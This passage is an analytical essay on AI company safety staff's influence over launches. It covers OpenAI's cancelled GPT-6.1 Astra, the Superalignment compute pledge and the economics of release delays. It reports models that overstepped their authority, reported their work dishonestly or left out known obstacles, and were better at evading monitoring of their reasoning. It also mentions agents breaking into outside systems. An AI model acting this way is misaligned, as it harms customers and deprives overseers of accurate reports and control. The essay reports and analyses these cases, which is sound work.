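They may also be hard to fix without making the model less useful. Jain said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Mother Jones reports that the company wants a model to proceed with a task on its own, but not to take shortcuts to an easy answer, a fault that people in the industry call "laziness". A model that has learned to finish the job no matter what is presumably more likely to overstep its authority, but one that stops too readily isn't much help.

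OpenAI had restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking features, but it couldn't easily have solved this problem the same way. A criminal who wants an exploit has to ask for one, and the company can block the request, but a model that oversteps might do so when an ordinary customer asks it to tidy up a database. If OpenAI had limited the model to a few customers, those customers would still have faced the problem.

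The Preparedness Framework did not obviously require the cancellation either, since it covers dangerous abilities and GPT-6.1 Astra's reported problems were disobedience and dishonesty. The decision more closely matches OpenAI's promise, made after the flattery scandal of 2025, to block launches over deception and unreliability. This time, besides testers' impressions, the company had two poor results and a predecessor to compare them with.

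The published accounts don't give those results or the score the model needed, so outsiders can't check whether it failed narrowly, as "didn't quite meet" suggests. Jain told the Journal that OpenAI had an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026).

They also don't say whether Sam Altman made the decision himself or left it to someone he had designated. Given Jain's position and the reasons Jain gave, the safety department's tests very probably prompted the cancellation. But Jain was explaining the company's decision, and we don't know whether the safety staff recommended cancelling the model, asked for a delay or only reported the results.

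Cancelling the launch was easier for OpenAI than holding back Bard would have been for Google, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and OpenAI still had a new flagship model to sell. The pause on training with outside tools may also have made GPT-6.1 Astra harder to repair by October. OpenAI had reasons for caution beyond the test results, since on the same Monday it apologised for its June hacking of Australian government websites.

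### What customers got instead

The cancellation applied to one model, and OpenAI kept releasing others, including GPT-6.1 Sol, from its cheaper line of models for everyday work. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2 October 2026) links to the GPT-6.1 Sol announcement.

On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers therefore got an improved Astra 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended launch date in October. OpenAI says the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the cancelled model or a separate one. If it is a repaired version, the cancellation was in practice a delay of a few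 weeks.

The replacement had a fault similar to one that contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend), particularly in long tasks it carries out by itself, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", apparently about this problem.

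OpenAI cancelled one model partly because it reported its work less honestly than GPT-6 Astra, and seven weeks later released another that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. The two decisions may have been consistent, since not mentioning an obstacle could be a milder fault than misreporting what the model did, and the new model seems to have stayed within its scope about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI may also have become less strict once it had a better product ready. We would need all three models' scores on the same tests to know which explanation is right.

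The system card also reports that before the launch, staff found in safety tests that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had become easier to trick into answering dangerous questions, so they adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse. thezvi says this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI again restricted the hacking features and planned to offer a version with fewer refusals only to a small, separately approved group.

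Two other findings did not stop the release. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He acknowledges that, for now, monitors can catch some attempts at sabotage or escape if they check both a model's reasoning and its actions.

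### Who prompted the changes

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He said this while suggesting that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. His statement is the only evidence here, and it doesn't establish what the concerns were or who raised them.

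The cases differ most in how long the delay was and how much is known about who caused it:

| Release | Outcome | Length of delay | Main evidence | Did named safety staff prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Delayed, in stages | Nine months for the full model | OpenAI's public statements | Not shown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted | None known | Anthropic's limits on access | Not shown |
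| GPT-6 Astra | Restricted | None known | OpenAI's launch documents | Not shown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | 17 to 47 days until a replacement | Jain's statements | Probably Jain's department, but nobody has said so |
| Muse | Delayed | Unknown | Zuckerberg's statement | Not shown |

The last column is nearly empty partly because companies announce these decisions as their own, and an executive who gives in to a safety researcher has little reason to tell the public.

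GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest counterexample to the view that AI companies always put launch dates ahead of safety. OpenAI had planned to release the model within weeks and was competing closely with Anthropic, but it cancelled the launch because its own tests had found faults. Critics such as William Saunders and Jan Leike could fairly reply that OpenAI did so only after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The cancellation would be stronger evidence of safety staff's influence if it had come before those public failures.

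## The computing power promised to the Superalignment team

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, and safety staff need computing power to run such tests and develop better ones. They compete for it with colleagues who are training the next model or serving customers. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a large amount of computing power to the kind of safety research led by its Superalignment team. By most accounts, the team got very little of it, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year.

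This case is evidence of how much bargaining power safety staff had when they wanted something expensive that the company had already agreed to provide, though no release decision depended on the promise.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it with the vast amounts of computing power the plan required. Jan Leike, who led the new Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, called this turning "compute into alignment".

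Leike explained the figure later that month in Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview. The compute OpenAI had "secured" included chips on order as well as chips it already had. The company wanted a share large enough to show it was serious, but a much larger share might have made people doubt that it could still train leading models. Leike thought the pledge was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly larger than all others combined. His team had about 20 people at the time.

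OpenAI's announcement did not make entirely clear who would get the compute. Its opening summary introduced the new team and then dedicated the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team, but the main text said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team", because another team good at running things at scale might end up using much of it. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise without giving the Superalignment team the full 20%, as long as it used the compute for superintelligence alignment. The announcement treated work on the safety of current products like ChatGPT as separate.

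Leike was optimistic about getting more computing power than OpenAI had promised. He told Wiblin that nobody had forced the company to make the commitment, and that his team could make a strong case for more if it had a good plan for using it.

### What the team received

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the Superalignment team never got close to that amount. He spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and the team's share was always far below 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among the executives involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's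 requests for comment.

All six sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. But their account matches the complaint about compute that Leike made publicly when he resigned in May 2024.

In 2026 the New Yorker reported, in passages that thezvi quotes, that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If so, the percentage may overstate how much useful work the team could do. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two investigations may have had fewer than ten separate sources between them.

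The New Yorker also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike, whom the magazine interviewed, may be the source, in which case this is one person's memory of a private conversation. If the account is accurate, a senior executive involved in allocating the compute didn't regard the promise as binding.

Leike told the New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". Some researchers apparently stayed at OpenAI partly because of computing power that never arrived, which supports the critics' complaint that companies benefit from committing to safety even when they don't act on it.

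### Before or after November 2023?

Five of Kahn's six sources said the shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work or helped run the team again. According to the sources, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. The sixth source said the shortage was unrelated to those events and had affected the team from the beginning.

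Both accounts could be largely true if the team was short of compute from the start and the shortage later got worse. Leike complained about "the past few months", which fits a decline after November, but we can't tell from that whether the team had enough before then.

When the shortage began matters to anyone who hopes to influence a company from inside. If it began in July 2023, even a cofounder who was also chief scientist and a board member could not get OpenAI to keep a promise it had just published. If it began in November, the team had depended on one man and went short of computing power when he lost a fight over something else. OpenAI's safety teams similarly depended on Murati when they wanted more time before a launch.

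### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or only 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

These readings imply very different amounts of computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. The pledge was then for 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. OpenAI was also buying more chips, which the pledge didn't cover. If its total reached 300 units, those 5 units would be only 1.7% of it.

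| Reading of the pledge | Units in each of the first three years | Units in the fourth year | Early share if OpenAI's total is 100 units | Early share if the total is 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | 1% to 2% | 0.3% to 0.7% |

In 2023, a sceptical listener asked Wiblin whether 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured so far might end up small relative to its future total. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, and that it was much more than a threefold increase.

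The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is hard to reconcile with the first reading. For 20 units to be 2% of OpenAI's compute, the company would have needed 1,000 units, ten times what it had owned and ordered in July 2023. An even spread is easier to reconcile with the figure. Five units are 1% to 2% of a total between 250 and 500 units, so OpenAI's compute would have had to reach at least two and a half times the July total while the team existed. That is a lot to add in ten months, especially since the original 100 units already included chips that OpenAI had only ordered.

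### Was OpenAI saving the compute for later?

The reported share best fits the reading in which OpenAI held back most of the compute until the fourth year. There was also a reasonable case for waiting. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to learn how to use the compute well. The team would need the most compute once OpenAI had an automated researcher to run. Giving 20 people a fifth of the company's chips in the first year could have wasted many of the chips.

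The refused flex requests don't count much against this reading, since a company that was saving compute for later might well turn down early requests. But other reported facts fit it badly:

- Nobody told the team that its compute would come later. Researchers who expected a large increase in 2026 would have needed to plan for it.
- Murati reportedly told Leike that the pledge had never been realistic. Had there been a schedule, she could have told him to wait.
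- OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. It could still give the compute to other researchers, but it had lost the people it had called its main bet on the problem.

If the promise allowed OpenAI to provide the computing power late in the four-year period, the company has not broken the promise as worded, because the period doesn't end until July 2027. But there is little sign that anyone at OpenAI was planning to do that.

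### How the promise changed

On 22 July 2024, two months after Kahn's report, Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment. If the answer was no, they wanted to know what percentage of its computing resources the company was dedicating to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that he said the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years". The way the senators had worded their question, answering yes meant he did not have to give the actual percentage.

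In a 1 August post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July. He was right that the original pledge had never been for one team only. But OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and safety efforts across the company could also include filters for ChatGPT or routine tests before a launch. Counting work the company had to do anyway would make 20% much easier to reach.

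His wording also left out "secured to date", so a reader could easily think he meant a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, including chips bought since the original promise. The new version sounded more generous and let the company count more kinds of work.

### What the team published

In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, according to Kahn. The weaker model stood in for people, who may eventually have to supervise systems smarter than they are.

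Leike had described this line of research to Filan in July. Researchers split existing sets of problems into easy ones, which a small model could solve, and harder ones. They then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on the whole set. If good behaviour carried over reliably from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't, people would only have to supervise the tasks they can check. Leike also hoped to use such methods to check a model after training, for example by asking it whether some code had a hidden flaw.

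The team could therefore do useful research with the compute it had. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas, which the article doesn't describe. We can't know what the team would have discovered with ten times as many chips.

### How a research budget affects a launch

The Superalignment team did not decide whether GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o was safe to release. Other teams handled existing models, and Leike told Filan that his team was working on "a problem that we don't have yet".

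Leike did expect the research to matter for launches later, and described to Filan the kind of launch that worried him most. In it, a company has a capable model that is probably safe, but a few experts still have doubts. Releasing it would earn, say, a billion dollars a week. The company agrees to wait a week, and then another, while the experts' checks remain inconclusive and commercial pressure grows. His solution was to get much better at measuring whether a model does what people intend, so that the decision would not depend on a few experts' doubts.

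OpenAI's testers lacked some of the measurements they needed to judge the flattering update to ChatGPT in 2025, and a similar lack left the company unsure whether GPT-6 Astra was hiding its abilities. More compute in 2023 might not have prevented either problem. Still, a company that gives this kind of research too little compute weakens its safety staff's objections at later launches, even if it never overrules anyone.

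The best defence of OpenAI's choice is that it had more urgent safety work to do. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. That change could do more for the next launch than the Superalignment team would have. But they wrote this within days of releasing GPT-4o, and OpenAI had squeezed that model's tests for catastrophic risk into about a week, so the more practical work also seemed to lack some of what it needed.

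### The teams that followed

After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI told the roughly 25 people remaining on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved them into its broader research arm. That could help them get their methods adopted, but could also make it harder to protect their time and compute from their new colleagues' deadlines.

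The AGI Readiness team lasted a few months longer than the Superalignment team. Rosie Campbell, a member, testified in May 2026 that she learned at the end of 2024 that the team would be dissolved (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI offered the members a chance to find other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. She also said the Superalignment team ended in late 2024, but she probably misremembered, since Kahn had reported its end in May 2024.

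During cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power. She agreed that the company needed it for commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's investigation, says that OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or something comparably bad, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may have misunderstood the term, and OpenAI still has a large safety department, now under Mia Glaese. But once a team is closed, nobody has the job of asking for the compute it was promised, so the promise can lapse even if the company never withdraws it.

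### Later promises of money and chips

OpenAI's newer commitments are mostly money, and often go to people outside the company. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The New Yorker had estimated that the 20% pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, over 130 times as much. Researchers supported by the fund don't depend on OpenAI for their jobs, but they can't object to its launches from inside the company.

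The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has promised far larger sums. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation pledged $1 billion over the next year, after an earlier commitment of $25 billion with no time frame. The money is also for health research and for reducing AI's effects on jobs and mental health, so it can't be compared directly with a pledge of computing power for alignment.

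Under the agreements of November 2026, OpenAI promised Apollo Research the "tools and compute needed" for independent tests, in a passage that thezvi quotes. Apollo is sending six people for four months. A promise to supply what a particular test needs is easier to check than a promised percentage of computing power, because Apollo can report which questions it couldn't assess.

No leading AI company is known to publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety work. OpenAI gave another 20% figure in 2026, for the extra computing its new monitoring system uses. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, though this varies with the task. Detectors that need little computing check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious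 to more capable AI agents. The figure doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's chips, budget or staff devoted to alignment.

This arrangement may still serve safety staff better than the 2023 pledge did. OpenAI requires the monitoring when it trains its more capable models by trial and error or tests them with outside tools, so the compute for monitoring grows with that training and testing. Anthropic's safety policy gave its security team similar leverage when the team asked for more staff. Leike's team had no such rule to cite, and OpenAI could fall behind on its pledge without having to stop any training or release.

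## What a delay achieves when rivals launch

Safety staff can delay only their own company's models. If they delay a launch by six months and a rival releases a similar model two months in, anyone who wants to misuse the technology can use the rival's model. The delay might therefore do little to reduce the risk, even though the staff changed their company's decision.

Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and both had kept them from the public.

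### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* attributes the decision to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. NDTV reported that Amodei gave the same reason on a podcast in February 2026 and added that a race might have left too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

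These accounts agree, but they all come from Anthropic or its chief executive, and none mentions safety staff persuading him to delay. The case is therefore better evidence of what a delay achieves than of who can bring one about.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Amodei decided to delay Claude, and the race he had feared began anyway. By 8 March 2023 Anthropic had started to deploy Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic had waited about six months, but for roughly half of that time people could use ChatGPT, a similar chatbot. Amodei told TIME that he suspected he had done the right thing, though it was "not totally clear-cut".

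Claude may have influenced OpenAI even though Anthropic held it back. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter suggested that OpenAI employees had heard what Claude could do, and gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This is speculation, but a company can put pressure on its rivals by building an impressive model, even without releasing it.

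Google also abandoned its caution soon after ChatGPT came out, and by March 2023 it had launched Bard over its own reviewers' objections. A company that loses its lead by waiting may listen to its safety staff less afterwards, and those staff could easily overlook this drawback of delay.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a company has a model ready but delays it by *d* months, and a rival will release a comparable model *t* months from now. The delay postpones public access to the new ability by the smaller of the two numbers, min(*d*, *t*).

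If *d* is 6 months and *t* is 2 months, the public gets the ability two months later than it otherwise would. For the other four months, the rival has the market to itself. If the safety staff had won a one-year delay, the public would still have waited only two months.

If the rival also agrees to wait six months, it launches after eight months instead of two, so the first company's model comes out first and the public waits the full six months. But if a third company is four months behind and hasn't joined the agreement, the public waits only four months.

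| Situation | Company's delay (*d*) | Time until a rival launches (*t*) | How much longer the public waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company waits alone | 6 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| It waits alone for longer | 12 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Its only rival also waits six months | 6 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| The rival waits, but a third company doesn't | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months |
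| Claude in 2022 | About 6 months | About 3 months | About 3 months |

Safety staff therefore gain most from a delay when their company is far ahead. OpenAI was far ahead with GPT-4, so most of the time it spent on testing probably kept the model's abilities from the public. If a rival has already launched, *t* is zero and waiting no longer keeps those abilities from the public. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies reflect similar reasoning, since both give the company more freedom to go ahead once a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model.

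### What the model leaves out

In the model, the two companies' products are equally dangerous, but many faults are specific to one product. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the system overstepped its instructions, and a rival's launch would not have exposed OpenAI's customers to that fault. A delay that fixes such a problem helps even if a competitor launches the next day. Delays help less against deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

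The company also gets all six months to study its model, even if the public waits only two. How useful that time is depends on how much researchers can learn from the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that another year or two of work before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

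That argument is slightly at odds with Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude for safety research. But a company that delays a release can keep building its next model while it studies the current one. Amodei's essay is about slowing development itself, which is a bigger sacrifice and needs a better reason.

A delay can also lead rivals to slow down, if nobody has launched, or to speed up because they see a chance to get ahead. The delaying company loses revenue that it could have spent on its next model or on safety research. Other companies might also copy the delay, and much of the disagreement about acting alone is over how likely that is.

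### Wasted time or a useful precedent?

In chatainews' *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), Amodei explains why acting alone might fail by comparing withholding Claude to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. AI companies that take risks win customers from those that hold back. With *d* at 6 and *t* at 2, the cautious company gives up four months of sales without keeping anything from the public in that time. If it did this with every model, it might fall behind, and its caution would then affect fewer people.

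Amodei's answer is what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company sets an example and its competitors feel pressure to match it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

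He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If the best safety practices are still far from good enough, as he believes, the safety gains don't justify the faster race to superintelligence.

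The record supports Amodei on practices that are easier to adopt. Google DeepMind adopted a safety framework resembling Anthropic's within months, and on the day Amodei proposed taking in outside evaluators, OpenAI promised to do so. Copying a delay is much harder, because the company has to give up a launch or slow its own progress. Other companies also have little to copy unless they know about the delay and the reasons for it. The explanation in *Core views* came out more than three months after ChatGPT's release.

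Amodei has since offered a better example. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic held back Mythos for four months. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting from February to June 2026. If so, Anthropic waited while it was ahead, which is when a delay does most to keep an ability from the public under the simple model. But selected organisations could use a preview during part of that period, and the evidence of Anthropic's restraint again comes mainly from Amodei himself.

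### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

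They wanted society to have the option of a delay later, and did not ask their employers to postpone anything. Many more people could support that option than would have signed a call for an immediate pause.

The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic. People that senior have far more influence over a release than an ordinary safety researcher, yet they too wanted government help. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

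### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay went further than the employees had by calling for a slower pace now. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

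1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company is keeping its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace. They did not all mean the same thing by it. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would make it harder for customers to misuse AI, but would not prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during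 OpenAI's own testing.

Companies have made the most progress on the first step. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI signed its agreements in November. These arrangements may make the second step easier, because a company is more likely to wait if someone independent can confirm that its rivals are waiting too.

The second step has raised a problem under competition law. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, regulators might treat rival companies as a cartel if they simply agreed to slow down together, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. By November the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were advising companies on the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

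Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump, whose support would help most, rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. The US and Chinese governments later agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help them manage an emergency but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

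### Anthropic waits for six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That work could reduce risk whatever rivals did.

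Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic decides for itself when it is ready. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches believes there was a real delay.

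Anthropic also kept selling new models, including two it released on 9 November. It continued smaller research projects during the delay, and Amodei expects these to make up some of the lost time. As with OpenAI's training pauses, we can't yet tell whether the delay will postpone any launch.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that the shares were also joining a major index that day, which forced some funds to buy them. So the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution, though it is weak evidence against the idea that they always penalise it.

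Rivals did not stop either. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered Amodei within hours with their own proposal rather than a matching delay. According to UA.News, they want flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and the limits would rise as safety methods improve. They did not explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

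### Making everyone wait

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable, although safety work may continue. Amodei now wants Congress to require every company at the frontier to wait at least 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Such a law would address the weakness in the simple model, because the rivals it covers couldn't use the waiting period to get ahead.

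It would be much harder to apply to China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American companies waited and the Chinese companies carried on, the Chinese companies would catch up within about a year. In the model, *t* would be 6 to 12 months, however long the Americans were willing to wait.

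Whether that is enough depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a big difference. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He and his colleagues think getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, and so would probably require an agreement with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would restart research, but go only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

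## Why credit for a launch change is hard to assign

A launch delay that reduces risk counts as a reason to take a safety job only if safety staff caused the delay. Companies often change a launch for several reasons at once, and the reason they announce may not be the main one.

### Four conditions

A launch change is the work of safety staff if four things are true:

1. Someone on the safety staff objected to the planned release or reported a danger in it.
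2. They did so before the company decided to change the launch.
3. Whoever made the decision knew about the warning.
4. The company would otherwise have gone ahead as planned.

Several of the cases fail at least one condition. Marcus Williams was publicly worried about GPT-6 Astra but isn't known to have opposed its release. The Google leaders who approved Bard may never have learned that two reviewers wanted to block it. If the leaders had held Bard back without knowing this, the reviewers' recommendation could not have been the reason.

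The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the warning. It also gives an odd result when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose that either employees' opposition or investors' opposition alone would have stopped ChatGPT's adult mode. Then OpenAI would have shelved the feature even if one group had not objected, so neither group meets the condition. It would be fairer to say that they share the credit. But the condition should still matter to someone choosing a career, because in that situation her objection would have made no difference.

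### Other reasons a launch might change

Six other causes can produce the same delay or cancellation:

| Other cause | Where it may have applied | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unready product | Adult mode | Lists of unfixed faults, or poor results in ordinary quality tests |
| Legal exposure | Adult mode, after the lawsuits over suicides | Advice from the company's lawyers just before the decision |
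| Shortage of chips | No clear case | Other launches slipping at the same time |
| Bad publicity | Withdrawal of the flattering ChatGPT update | A decision that followed complaints, with no new test result |
| Government pressure | GPT-6.1 Astra | Contact with officials, or a hearing close to the launch date |
| Executives who already agreed | Anthropic's first Claude | Earlier plans or statements showing that they meant to wait |

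If a company doesn't yet have enough chips to run a new model for all its customers, it could easily hide the shortage, since it loses nothing by saying that it is taking extra time for safety.

Safety staff may also have influenced a delay that a company attributes to an unready product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with people who work on AI ethics at technology companies. One of them, called Kate in the paper, very rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and offers to help them make a better product instead. If her advice delayed a launch, the company's records might mention only a quality problem.

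A launch change may require both safety staff and legal or political pressure. An executive who fears a lawsuit still needs someone to tell her that the model is faulty, and she might ignore the fault if she didn't fear a lawsuit. An executive who already wanted to wait may think so because safety staff spent years persuading him, though an outsider would struggle to prove it.

### Testing two OpenAI cases

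OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was dishonest and overstepped its instructions, and the case meets the first three conditions fairly well. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped the launch after its researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing, so the warning came before the decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the test results as the reason for the cancellation, so whoever made the decision almost certainly knew about them.

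Most of the news articles retell one Wall Street Journal report. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that CNBC also obtained a statement, but that came from Jain too. A dozen articles that rely on the same official should count as roughly one source.

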